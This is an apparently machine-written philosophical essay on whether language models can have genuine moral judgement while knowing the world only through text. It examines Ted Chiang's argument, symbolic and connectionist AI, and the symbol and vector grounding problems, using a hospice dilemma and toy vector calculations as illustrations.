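# Whether Moral Judgement in AI Can Rest on Symbols Alone

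## The argument that words alone cannot give moral judgement

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. People ask these models moral as well as practical questions, and the answers often read like a thoughtful person's advice. Some writers think the models can imitate ethics but not practise it, because they know the world only through words and other symbols, while good moral judgement depends on a different kind of contact with reality, such as feeling, perception or wordless insight.

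Suppose a woman writes to a model about her mother, who is in a hospice with perhaps two weeks to live and keeps asking when her son will visit. He will not come, and has told his sister that he wants nothing more to do with the family. The woman wants to know whether she should tell her mother. A sensible answer from a current model might begin with a question about whether her mother has ever said how much she wants to know, and a reminder that someone who keeps asking may already half suspect. It might then explain the difference between lying and leaving something unsaid, and offer a reply that is true without being brutal, such as "I don't think he will come, and I'm sorry, but I'm here." It might also include a suggestion that the daughter consider whether telling would help her mother or mainly relieve herself.

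A hospice chaplain could give the same advice almost word for word. But the chaplain has sat with dying people, has seen people's faces when they hear such news, and has perhaps lost a parent. The model has done none of this. That may make its judgement defective, or it may only mean that the judgement came from a different source.

### How a language model comes to answer

Developers first cut text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. If the text reads "she held her mother's hand", a network that gave "hand" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 receives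 about 4.6. The program then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. Nobody writes moral rules into the network at this stage. It becomes better at predicting accounts of deathbeds and family quarrels because the text contains many of them.

To write an answer, the network picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text. It can plan more than one token ahead, even though it produces only one at a time. Rob Wiblin makes this point in *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* (2026), an article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, where he says that models writing verse plan their rhymes at least a line in advance.

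A network fresh from pretraining only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare its attempts, and adjust it to make the preferred answers more likely. Some also describe in writing the character they want it to have. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, has published a long "constitution" for it. *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the company's statement that this document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Post-training seems to have considerably affected how models handle moral questions. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that early systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence looked hopeless, and that this changed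 with instruction-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

Current language models take images as well as text, and they work as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some also control machines. The philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, describes two systems, ELLMER and Google's Gemini Robotics, in which a language model coordinates a robot's perception, planning and movement.

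### Three premises and a conclusion

The case against the model has three premises:

1. The access premise: a language model's only contact with reality is through symbols.
2. The need premise: acute moral judgement needs some non-symbolic contact with what one is judging.
3. The no-substitute premise: nothing learned through symbols can do the work of that contact.

The conclusion is that a language model cannot have acute moral judgement, and that whatever looks like it is imitation.

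The no-substitute premise is distinct from the need premise. A ship's pilot needs to know where the rocks lie, and somebody once had to take soundings to find out, but the pilot can use a chart instead of taking them again. Similarly, moral knowledge might depend on somebody having felt grief or watched a deathbed, and text might still convey enough of what they learned to a reader who has done neither. The argument needs a reason to think that no text can do this.

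A critic can reject any one of the three premises without disputing the other two. The obvious objection to the access premise is that AI systems can use cameras and robots. A model that receives video of a patient flinching has more information than one that receives only a sentence reporting the flinch. A defender can reply that the video reaches the network as numbers, just as the sentence does, and that receiving a stream of pixel values is very different from sitting beside someone. The strength of this reply depends on what "symbolic" means, since the lists of numbers in which a model computes are not obviously symbols.

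Sentimentalists and rationalists have long disagreed about the need premise. Sentimentalists ground moral judgement in emotion, while rationalists hold that judging rightly means grasping and following reasons, which a thinker without the relevant feelings might also do. A rationalist can therefore accept that a model has only symbols, and that symbols never replace feeling, and still think it could judge well.

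Someone who rejects the no-substitute premise accepts that the chaplain learned something at bedsides and asks how much of it has been written down. Chaplains, nurses and grieving children have written a great deal. How much of their knowledge their writing contains, and how much of that a network learns, are partly questions of fact, so this premise is easier to test against evidence than the need premise.

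### What the conclusion would deny

"Cannot have moral judgement" could mean three things. The strongest claim is that models do not reach right verdicts, so the advice to the daughter was bad, or good only by luck. A weaker claim is that models can reach right verdicts, but not for the right reasons. On this reading, the model recommended telling the mother the truth gently because such recommendations tend to follow questions like the daughter's, and not because the mother wished to know. The third claim is that a model might respond to the right reasons without being moved by them. It could correctly identify why deceiving the mother would be wrong and still not care whether she died deceived.

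People, too, can do the right thing without being moved by the moral reasons for it, or understand those reasons without caring. A doctor may break bad news honestly only because the hospital requires it, and a bored adviser may see why honesty matters in a case and feel nothing. Evidence has to address the specific version of the argument being made. A thousand good answers would be strong evidence against the claim that models cannot reach right verdicts, but would not show whether anything in the model cares.

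Moral judgement also involves two skills, and the argument threatens one more than the other. Moral reasoning is working from the facts of a case through reasons to a conclusion about what to do. Moral acuity is noticing what matters morally in a particular situation and giving it the right weight. Suppose the daughter's message had ended with two passing remarks, that she has not slept since Sunday and that her brother was always the favourite. An adviser could reason faultlessly about honesty and the rights of the dying, yet overlook both remarks and so miss that the daughter is exhausted and that an old hurt may be pushing her towards telling. Conversely, a night nurse may see from the doorway that this is the wrong hour for the news but be unable to explain how she knew.

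The psychologist James Rest drew a related distinction in 1986. According to Viktor Dörfler and Giles Cuthbert's *Dubito Ergo Sum* (2024), Rest divided moral decision-making into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and courage. Sensitivity roughly matches the noticing part of acuity, and judgement roughly matches reasoning. Motivation and courage concern being moved.

The daughter has done much of the noticing before she types her question. Out of everything that happened that week, she picked her mother's repeated question and her brother's refusal, and the model reasons from those details. So the argument is stronger against a model's acuity than against its reasoning, and it is strongest where the model would have to notice the relevant details itself.

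### Chiang's version, and a broader one

The best-known recent statement of something like the argument is the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's essay "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious", published in *The Atlantic* on 3 June 2026. Chiang asks whether a language model could be conscious and, if it has feelings, whether it could receive moral instruction, and he answers no to both. He argues that people respond to moral problems emotionally as well as intellectually, and that the emotional response grows out of a lifetime of making decisions, seeing how they affect others, and being affected by other people's decisions. He also argues that emotion requires a body, since desperation, for instance, is inseparable from stress hormones. Chiang concludes that a language model can only rephrase moral reasoning that people have already written down, because it has neither the body nor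 the history.

Chiang's argument uses all three premises. He calls language models intrinsically ungrounded from reality, which is close to the access premise; the emotional history is his version of the need premise; and the claim about rephrasing is the no-substitute premise. He half raises the argument's weak point himself. He recalls that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need an inner life, and that IBM's Deep Blue then beat Garry Kasparov without one. He allows that professional programming may not need one either, but says that moral reasoning is "categorically different". The only difference he gives is that moral reasoning needs felt emotion, which is the point his opponents dispute. His claim about rephrasing also has a poor record. The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Contra Chiang on Machine Consciousness*,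 notes that in 2023 Chiang said much the same about language models in general, calling them a "blurry JPEG of the web", and that models have since produced novel mathematical proofs. Those proofs don't show that models can reason morally, but they do mean that "it only rephrases" needs an argument specific to morals.

Chiang also objects that a moral agent must be able to deserve credit and blame, and no court can fine or imprison a program. This objection bears on whether a model could be a full moral agent, but much less on whether it judges well, because advice can be wise even if its source cannot be punished for mistakes.

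*Don't Dethrone Consciousness*, an essay from the same week, describes Chiang's case as essentially a secular version of Pope Leo XIV's, which holds that AI systems cannot understand their own outputs or make moral judgements. The Pope holds that no AI could ever be conscious, whereas Chiang describes a possible route to consciousness. Machines with real or simulated bodies would first have to survive as well as a lizard does, and later match the social life of wolves. Chiang's objection is therefore to how people build language models, and it might not apply to a machine developed differently. Others, including the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist and several contemplative traditions, hold that what is missing is insight that words cannot convey.

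Dörfler and Cuthbert, who write from management studies and banking, say that moral judgement takes more than emotion. They argue that AI lacks understanding, the capacity to doubt itself, and the sensory grounding of knowledge, which they extend to abstract subjects under the name "indwelling", a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Doubt matters most to them, and their example of a moral mind at work is Hamlet, who is unsure of his facts and of his own motives. But the doubt they describe already includes sensing and understanding, so it poses no new obstacle for a critic who thinks that a model can understand without a body.

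Dörfler and Cuthbert offer thin evidence that AI does not understand. Their main example is Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player who in 2023 used the same trick to beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. A program that does not learn between games will fall for the same trick repeatedly, whatever it understands within a game, and a Go program is very different from a language model. They also doubted that a network could learn ethics from examples, since nobody knows how many types of moral decision there are or how many examples each would need. Language models avoided this problem by learning from ordinary text, without a catalogue of moral decisions. Dörfler and Cuthbert would leave most moral decisions to people but use AI to prompt people to doubt their own judgement, for instance by pointing out considerations they had missed.

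### Critics, and the functionalist alternative

Chiang's critics dispute different premises. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, objects that Chiang assumes sentimentalism and ignores rationalism. He grants that Chiang may be right, but sentimentalism is contested and Chiang gives little argument for it. The objection seems fair, and it leaves the need premise unproven rather than refuted.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* (2026), tries to refute the argument. If moral reasoning required emotion, he says, models should give bad answers to moral dilemmas, and they don't; Claude discusses meat-eating more reasonably than most people do. This is an objection to anyone who denies that models reach right verdicts. But Chiang can accept that they often do, because he thinks that models rephrase the reasoning of people who did have the emotions, and good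 reasoning will often still be good when rephrased. Readers who disagree with Bentham's Bulldog about meat will also judge Claude's answers differently. His other point, which is harder to answer, is that someone who wants help with a decision may not mind whether the adviser "really understands morality", so long as the advice is useful.

Chiang describes conversations with a model as disguised sentence continuation. Shevlin replies that almost anything can be accurately described in several ways at once. A baby is a mass of particles, an organism, and the child of Mr and Mrs Jones, and these descriptions are compatible. Shevlin is writing about consciousness, but the point also applies to moral judgement. "It predicted the next token" and "it took the mother's wishes into account" could both be true of the same answer, and the first description doesn't settle whether the second is true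 of a given model.

Brophy assumes, with the sceptics, that language models have no consciousness, genuine understanding or intentions, but argues that this does not matter for deciding whether to use them. He calls his position moral functionalism, and its only test is whether a system reliably behaves as a human moral agent would. That includes responding to the morally relevant facts, accepting correction, and giving the people affected an explanation that satisfies them. The explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a justification that the model constructs afterwards and that holds up as ethical argument.

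He expects people to call this moral fakery, and he accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous man without being one, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous man would do. He adds that humans are not so different, since psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have found that people often judge by intuition and come up with reasons later. He also argues that if society insisted on real understanding first, it would have to rule out most advanced AI, which is already in use.

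As an answer to the three-premise argument, this changes the subject, though reasonably for a hospital or a regulator choosing what to allow. It concedes that the model lacks understanding and is not moved, and relies entirely on its conduct. The difficulty is showing that the model behaves "reliably", since nobody can test it on every family it will advise, and trust in it has to extend to cases nobody has checked. There is reason to expect good answers in those cases if the model responds to what makes an answer good, but a model that only gives familiar replies to familiar questions would fail when the case is unfamiliar. Brophy's list of ten criteria reflects this problem. It includes context sensitivity, which involves picking out the morally relevant features of a messy situation, and moral imagination, which he illustrates with a model trained on writing from the slave-owning American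 South that would still side with Huckleberry Finn when he helps Jim escape. Both criteria require acuity, though they are stated in terms of behaviour, and a model that could only repeat the judgements in its training text would fail them.

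## What "symbolic" means and which sense fits language models

The claim that a language model's only contact with reality is through symbols can mean three things. "Symbolic" can describe how the model computes, if it applies explicit rules to discrete signs. It can describe what the model learned from, namely text. Or it can mean that the model only ever has stand-ins for things. A model could be symbolic in one of these senses but not the others, so the access premise has to be tested separately for each.

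### Symbols handled by rules

Symbolic AI is the older approach to AI, in which programs manipulate discrete symbols by explicit rules. Its best-known theory comes from Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine whose symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and whose processes create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Any symbol may designate anything, so the sign for a dog need not resemble a dog. Newell and Simon hypothesised that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Every intelligent thing, including people, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and a large enough symbol system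 could be organised to be intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that might be false.

A classic example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It controlled a simulated robot arm and some toy blocks on a table, and took instructions in typed English. Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that the program's model of this world was symbolic, not spatial, and consisted of facts such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red, and that B2 supports B3. When a user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, the program answered no, because a rule stated that only animate things could pick things up. When the user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, the program used the definition to check for steeples and then to build one.

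A moral program of this kind might contain the rule that anyone who kicks an animal acts cruelly. It could not judge someone who shoves a dog until a programmer added a rule about shoving, and that rule would need an exception for shoving a dog out of the path of a car. If language models worked like this, there would be good reason to doubt their moral judgement, because somebody would have had to list in advance everything that could matter.

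### What a neural network does instead

Language models come from a rival tradition called connectionism, which builds networks of simple units modelled loosely on nerve cells. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks in which each unit has a numerical activation and each connection has a strength, or weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight between them, so a unit with activation 0.8 and a connection of weight −0.5 reduces its neighbour's input by 0.4. The network's knowledge is in its weights, which training adjusts.

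Smolensky called these networks "subsymbolic". In symbolic AI a single symbol might stand for a dog, whereas in a network the concept of a dog is a pattern of activity over many units, each of which is also part of many other patterns. The individual activations are the "subsymbols". They usually don't correspond to anything with an English name, and the network combines them by arithmetic. The approach's best-known critics, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), described it similarly. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, they objected to connectionism because it tried to produce intelligent behaviour without storing or operating on structured symbolic expressions.

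A small example with invented numbers shows how such a system can get from words to something like a moral verdict. Give each important word a vector, which is just a list of numbers:

- "kicked" is (3, 0, 1)
- "fed" is (0, 3, 1)
- "dog" is (1, 1, 3)

Adding the vectors for "kicked" and "dog" turns "He kicked the dog" into (4, 1, 4), and "He fed the dog" becomes (1, 4, 4) in the same way. We can measure how similar the two sentences are by first multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. We then divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Each length is the square root of 33, so the similarity is 24/33, or 0.73, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity is fairly high because both sentences are about a dog.

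Suppose the text continues "which was", and the next word must be "cruel" or "kind". Let "cruel" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "kind" the vector (0, 1, 0). For the kicking sentence, multiplying and adding as before gives "cruel" a score of 4 and "kind" a score of 1. To turn the scores into probabilities, we raise the number e (about 2.718) to each score, which gives 54.6 and 2.7, and divide each result by their sum. "Cruel" gets 0.95 and "kind" gets 0.05. For the feeding sentence, the probabilities are reversed. The table adds a sentence about shoving, with "shoved" as (2, 0, 1).

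| Sentence | Vector | Similarity to "He kicked the dog" | Probability of "cruel" | Probability of "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He kicked the dog | (4, 1, 4) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| He shoved the dog | (3, 1, 4) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| He fed the dog | (1, 4, 4) | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The sentence about shoving gets a slightly milder verdict than the one about kicking because their vectors are close but not identical, and no one had to write a rule about shoving.

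A real model's vectors contain thousands of numbers, which are learned in training. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training to predict the next token gives similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. The toy's first number tracks harm and its second tracks help, but individual numbers in a real model's vectors usually can't be interpreted this way. Simple addition also ignores word order, so the toy could not tell a man kicking a dog from a dog kicking a man. Language models handle word order through "attention", a step repeated in many layers that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, depending on what those tokens are and where they appear.

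A model that gives "cruel" a high probability does so by arithmetic on graded quantities, which is very different from looking up a rule. This does not show that the model understands what is wrong with kicking dogs.

Smolensky considered the objection that neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which manipulate ones and zeros by strict rules. A program that simulates a network does contain symbols, but they stand for the activations and weights of units. None stands for a dog or for cruelty, so the program has no rules about dogs or cruelty.

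### Symbols that appear by themselves

A more serious complication is that networks may develop something like symbols during training. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how the open model Llama3-70B works out abstract rules in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, a model that reads "cup dog cup", then "hat tree hat", then "pen leaf" should continue with "pen". They found three kinds of attention component that handle such problems in sequence. Components in the early layers convert the words into abstract variables, in effect labelling "pen" as A and "leaf" as B. Components in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict that an A should come next, and components in the later layers retrieve the word that A stands for. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that Chen and colleagues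 similarly found discrete-like internal states in models doing multi-digit arithmetic.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) followed this up by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks trained on few words and few rules relied on simple statistics at first and developed the symbolic mechanisms only with further training.

So there is arguably something symbolic inside a language model. Smolensky had expected something of the kind. He thought a network's behaviour might look like rule-following at a higher level of description, though that description would be incomplete or approximate. Still, nobody wrote these variables into the model, and Yang and colleagues found them in tasks about abstract patterns. We can infer little from such tasks about how a model handles a question about a dying mother.

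A critic would gain little even if moral answers do use such mechanisms. Cognitive scientists have long suspected that people need symbolic mechanisms for abstract thought, and Newell and Simon believed that every intelligent being has them. If human reasoning also depends on symbol processing, then symbol processing can't disqualify a model. The access premise is therefore mostly false as a claim about how language models compute, and the part that may be true does not distinguish models from people.

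### Learning from text

The claim that everything a model learned reached it as text is much stronger, and it is true of a model that has had only text-based pretraining. Such a model has processed many descriptions of dogs and deathbeds and has had no other source of information about either.

It is less true of models that also learn from pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one common method, in which a network learns to predict which images and captions belong together. The network ends up placing a photograph of a dog near the words "a brown dog" in the same space of vectors. Both reach the network as numbers, but the word "dog" is an arbitrary sign that a writer chose, while the brightness values in the photograph depend on the light that came off a particular dog, whatever anyone thought or wrote about it.

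The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) summarises the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between digital and analog signals. A signal carries a fact in digital form if it conveys only that fact and what follows from it, and in analog form if it also conveys more about the thing. The sentence "The patient flinched" is digital. A video of the flinch is analog because it also records how quickly she pulled away, which hand she was guarding, and whether she looked at her son first. Someone writing a report has to decide which of these details to mention, and will leave out any that seemed unimportant.

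The human feedback used in post-training is another source. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training can help connect a model's internal states to the world, which bears on the "symbol grounding problem" of how a sign comes to be about anything at all. Its relevance to the access premise is more modest. Someone's preference between two answers records how an actual person responded to them, rather than adding another passage that somebody had already written. But it records very little, often only that the person preferred answer A to answer B.

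Developers also train models on the results of their own actions. A model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the program passes its tests or fails. The result may come back as text, but that text depends on what the model did and what happened next. Under Newell and Simon's definition, a model has access to a file through the file's name if it can use that name to edit or delete the file. Moral matters rarely give such clear and prompt results. A failed test comes back within seconds, whereas the daughter who asked about her dying mother may never tell anyone how the conversation went. She might rate the advice before she has tried it. So, at least with present methods, learning from consequences probably does much less to correct a model's moral judgement than to correct the way it writes programs.

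### Stand-ins for reality

In the broadest sense, a symbol is anything that stands for something else, including a photograph, a vector or a pattern of nerve impulses. A language model is certainly symbolic in this sense. Human beings may be too, which is a problem for a critic who argues that moral judgement can't rest on symbols alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out the main argument for thinking so. Suppose you see a snow-covered churchyard. You could in principle have a hallucination you couldn't tell apart from this experience when no churchyard is there, and so you would not be in direct contact with one. If seeing and hallucinating are fundamentally the same kind of experience, then seeing does not consist in direct contact either.

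Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this. Indirect realists hold that the things we directly perceive are in the mind. In the example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception*, a coffee cup causes a flat yellow "sense datum", and we perceive the cup only by being aware of that datum. Intentionalists reject this inner object and say that seeing the churchyard means being in a state that represents the churchyard and was caused by it in the right way. On either view, the chaplain who sits beside a dying woman also depends on something in her own mind that stands for the woman. So if moral judgement required contact without any stand-ins, nobody would be capable of it.

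Naive realists, who are one kind of direct realist, reject the assumption that seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of experience. The two may be impossible to tell apart from the inside, but on their view, when you see the snow, the snow itself is part of your experience, and its whiteness helps to explain why things look white to you. They can also point out that seeing the churchyard, unlike thinking about it, depends on how it is now, since in the middle of winter you can still think about the churchyard in spring.

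If naive realists are right, people have a kind of contact with the world that representation alone cannot provide, and the access premise is again true of models but false of us. But the premise then depends on one side of an unsettled philosophical dispute. It is also unclear how much this contact would improve anyone's judgement. A perfect hallucination of a frightened patient would prompt the same thoughts about what to do for her as the sight of a real one. The naive realist can reply that only someone who really sees her knows that she is frightened. That is a real difference in knowledge, but not yet a difference in moral skill. Pointing out that a camera feeds a model only numbers does not help the critic either, because naive realists accept that nerves carry signals from the eye to the brain, and deny only that the signals are what we are aware of.

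### What non-symbolic contact could be

The need premise depends on the meaning of "non-symbolic", which is as ambiguous as "symbolic". It could refer to a way of processing information, a kind of content, or one of two kinds of knowledge.

The claim that moral judgement needs more than symbols could mean that it needs subsymbolic processing. Smolensky distinguished two ways people use knowledge. A beginner in physics consciously applies a formula one step at a time, and a symbolic program models that well. But he argued that perception, fluent speech and an expert's intuition come from a network-like process, not from following such rules unconsciously. His two main reasons were that rule-based programs were too brittle to match human expertise, and that experts' knowledge often proved impractical to write down as rules. The night nurse who sees from the doorway that this is the wrong hour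 for bad news, but cannot explain how, fits this account well. But language models also use subsymbolic processing. If that is what the nurse has, this account does not rule out a model having it too, though the model would still need the right information.

A second candidate is non-conceptual content. A mental state has non-conceptual content if it represents the world in a way that the person lacks the concepts to describe. The philosopher Gareth Evans introduced the idea in 1982. He pointed out that people can tell apart far more shades of colour than they have colour concepts for. Someone might see that two paint chips differ slightly but have only the concept "red" for both. Kelly's *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* quotes Evans as writing that "the senses yield non-conceptual information, whereas language embodies conceptual information". This is probably the best philosophical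 support for the access premise as a claim about text. If Evans is right, what the nurse sees includes something that no report of hers contains.

Christopher Peacocke developed Evans's view, and John McDowell opposed it, arguing that we do have a concept for every shade we can see, because we can think "that shade" while looking at it. McDowell insisted on this because he held that an experience can justify a belief only if the experience is itself conceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on non-conceptual content reports several objections. Having a concept arguably requires being able to use it again later, and people who can distinguish two very similar shades side by side often can't recognise either of them a moment afterwards. We also have to see the shade before we can think of it as "that shade", so the thought can hardly be what gives the experience its content. Animals and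 infants seem to see much as we do with few concepts or none. Kelly adds that a white sheet of paper can look different in different light although its colour has not changed, and "that colour" does not capture the difference.

The answer for language models depends little on which side is right. Suppose McDowell is right and the nurse has the concept "that expression" for the tightness around a patient's mouth. Someone who reads the phrase in a letter and cannot see the face still learns nothing from it. So on both views a written description loses some of what the nurse saw. Neither view rules out a network holding such detail if it received it from a camera. Adrian Cussins, another defender of non-conceptual content, thought that connectionist networks were its natural counterpart below the level of conscious thought.

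The third possibility is know-how. In the 1940s Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts, he thought that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. He also argued that if every intelligent act required a prior act of intelligently considering some fact, nobody could ever begin. Opponents reply that people often use what they know without considering it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob. Ryle's first argument is harder for them to answer. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and says truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You now know a fact about how to swim, but you might still be unable to do it. Some opponents answer that know-how is knowledge of the same fact in a "practical" form, which you lack, but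 they have found it hard to explain that form without relying on know-how.

Ryle's view gives some support to the claim that reading about sitting with the sick is no substitute for doing it. A chaplain knows when to stop talking and when to take someone's hand, and a person could read every book on pastoral care and still do both badly. But the argument does not carry over neatly to a language model. Ryle wrote that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", meaning that skills come gradually, through training. Pretraining and post-training are also gradual, and they change how the network behaves rather than adding a list of facts to it. The model acquires skill at producing text, which would include wording hard news gently, if it can do that. Practice at writing does not teach the separate skill of sitting with someone in silence.

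That leaves acquaintance, a term from Bertrand Russell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* explains that Russell meant being directly aware of something, without inferring anything and without needing to know any truths about it. To be acquainted with a thing is not to represent it, and one cannot be acquainted with what does not exist. This is as far from symbols as a relation to the world could be, and it may be close to what many people have in mind when they say that a machine "only has words". (Some contemplative traditions also speak of direct insight, but of a different kind.)

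Russell's notion of acquaintance is narrow, however. By the usual test, you are not acquainted with a thing if you could be in exactly the same state without it existing. This rules out tables, since you could be dreaming, and also other people's minds. What remains is mostly your own experience, such as a pain while you are feeling it. So the chaplain, however close she sits to the dying woman, is acquainted only with her own fear, grief and pain, not with the woman's fear. Some philosophers now defend acquaintance with physical objects, and others, following Wilfrid Sellars, reject the idea that anything is simply "given" to the mind. But a critic who relies on Russell's version is objecting that the model lacks felt experience of its own, and closeness to the patient is irrelevant to that objection.

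### The access premise that is left

The premise is worth defending only in a narrower form, which is that a language model has learned about human life mainly from what people chose to write down, and may never have felt what they wrote about. The first claim is a matter of degree and becomes less true as developers train models on more images, video and action. The second depends on whether a model can be conscious, and learning from a camera would not settle that.

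These are separate deficits, as the daughter's question shows. If she had written to the chaplain instead, the chaplain would have had only the same few sentences as the model, and could not have seen her face or her mother's. The chaplain would still have had her years at other bedsides and whatever she had felt there, and a critic has to explain why that past would make her reply wiser.

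## How words get their meaning, and whether text can supply it

One explanation is that the chaplain knows what her words are about. She learned "frightened" and "cruel" partly from frightened people and cruel acts, whereas a language model learned them from other words. A critic can conclude that the model means nothing by them, just as a parrot that says "I'm sorry for your loss" is not offering condolences.

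Philosophers use "grounding" to mean whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. If text cannot provide grounding, the no-substitute premise is true, because a system that means nothing by "cruel" cannot judge that anything is cruel.

### Three thought experiments

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle was arguing against the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. He argued that he does everything in the room that a computer does when it runs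 the program, so if this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either. He still thought that machines could understand, since he considered brains to be machines that do.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing. His critics think his head might then contain an understanding of Chinese that he has no access to. This dispute is hard to settle because both sides rely on intuitions about a rulebook far larger than anyone could use.

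Another reply was that the system would understand if it controlled a robot with cameras. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach him as more shapes. If he is right, sensors would not help a model understand, so the Chinese Room gives little support to a critic who thinks the model's problem is a lack of contact with the world.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could mean something to the system that uses it, and not only to the people who read the output. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In an English dictionary, you might look up "cruel" and find "causing suffering", then look up "suffering" and find "being in pain", then look up "pain" and find "suffering" again. You could learn every entry by heart and still only be able to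 define words with other words. To supply the missing contact with the world, Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to the senses, through stored traces of how things look and detectors for the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another.

Harnad thinks only some words need to be grounded directly. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he says that "apple" is directly grounded for him because he can recognise and handle apples. He estimates that a person who had about 1,000 such words could learn all the others in a dictionary from definitions, but those first 1,000 cannot be learned that way.

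Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only connects one thing inside the system to another. Something must still make the image represent dogs. Harnad can answer that he requires the ability to pick out real dogs, not just a stored image. The dispute is then whether this ability is the only way to connect a word to the world.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised a thought experiment about whether language models can learn meaning. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller used the story to argue that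 a system trained only on the form of language (the marks or signals themselves) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as a relation between those forms and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

They also predicted that if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would fail to give a good answer because it has never come across a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a version of the story in which the islanders might never notice the switch. The remaining claim is that the octopus's messages mean something only to the islanders.

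The main reply to this claim is that the islanders sent their signals because of coconuts, storms and hunger, so the patterns in the messages partly depend on how coconuts, storms and hungry people behave. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) adds that people can refer to Napoleon or to electrons without having perceived either, because other people have passed the reference on through their words. The octopus has therefore learned something that depends on coconuts, but to decide whether any of its internal states are about coconuts, we need a theory of what makes a state about something.

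### How a vector could be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on such theories. They accept that language models compute with vectors rather than the rule-governed symbols Harnad discussed, but they don't think this avoids his problem. A system that only relates numbers to other numbers seems to have the same problem as one that only relates words to other words. They call this the vector grounding problem and distinguish five things people mean by "grounding". The examples in the table are for the word "cruel".

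| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word with | Example for "cruel" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world that the word is about | Cruel acts |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds, feelings or movements | The remembered yelp of a dog |
| Relational | Other words | "Suffering", "deliberate", "kind" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's understanding of the word | Two people agreeing whether neglect counts as cruel |
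| Epistemic | A store of information | A database entry on animal welfare law |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect a word to something that helps only if it is already about the world. They allow a small exception for logical words such as "and", since its meaning may be no more than what follows from sentences that contain it.

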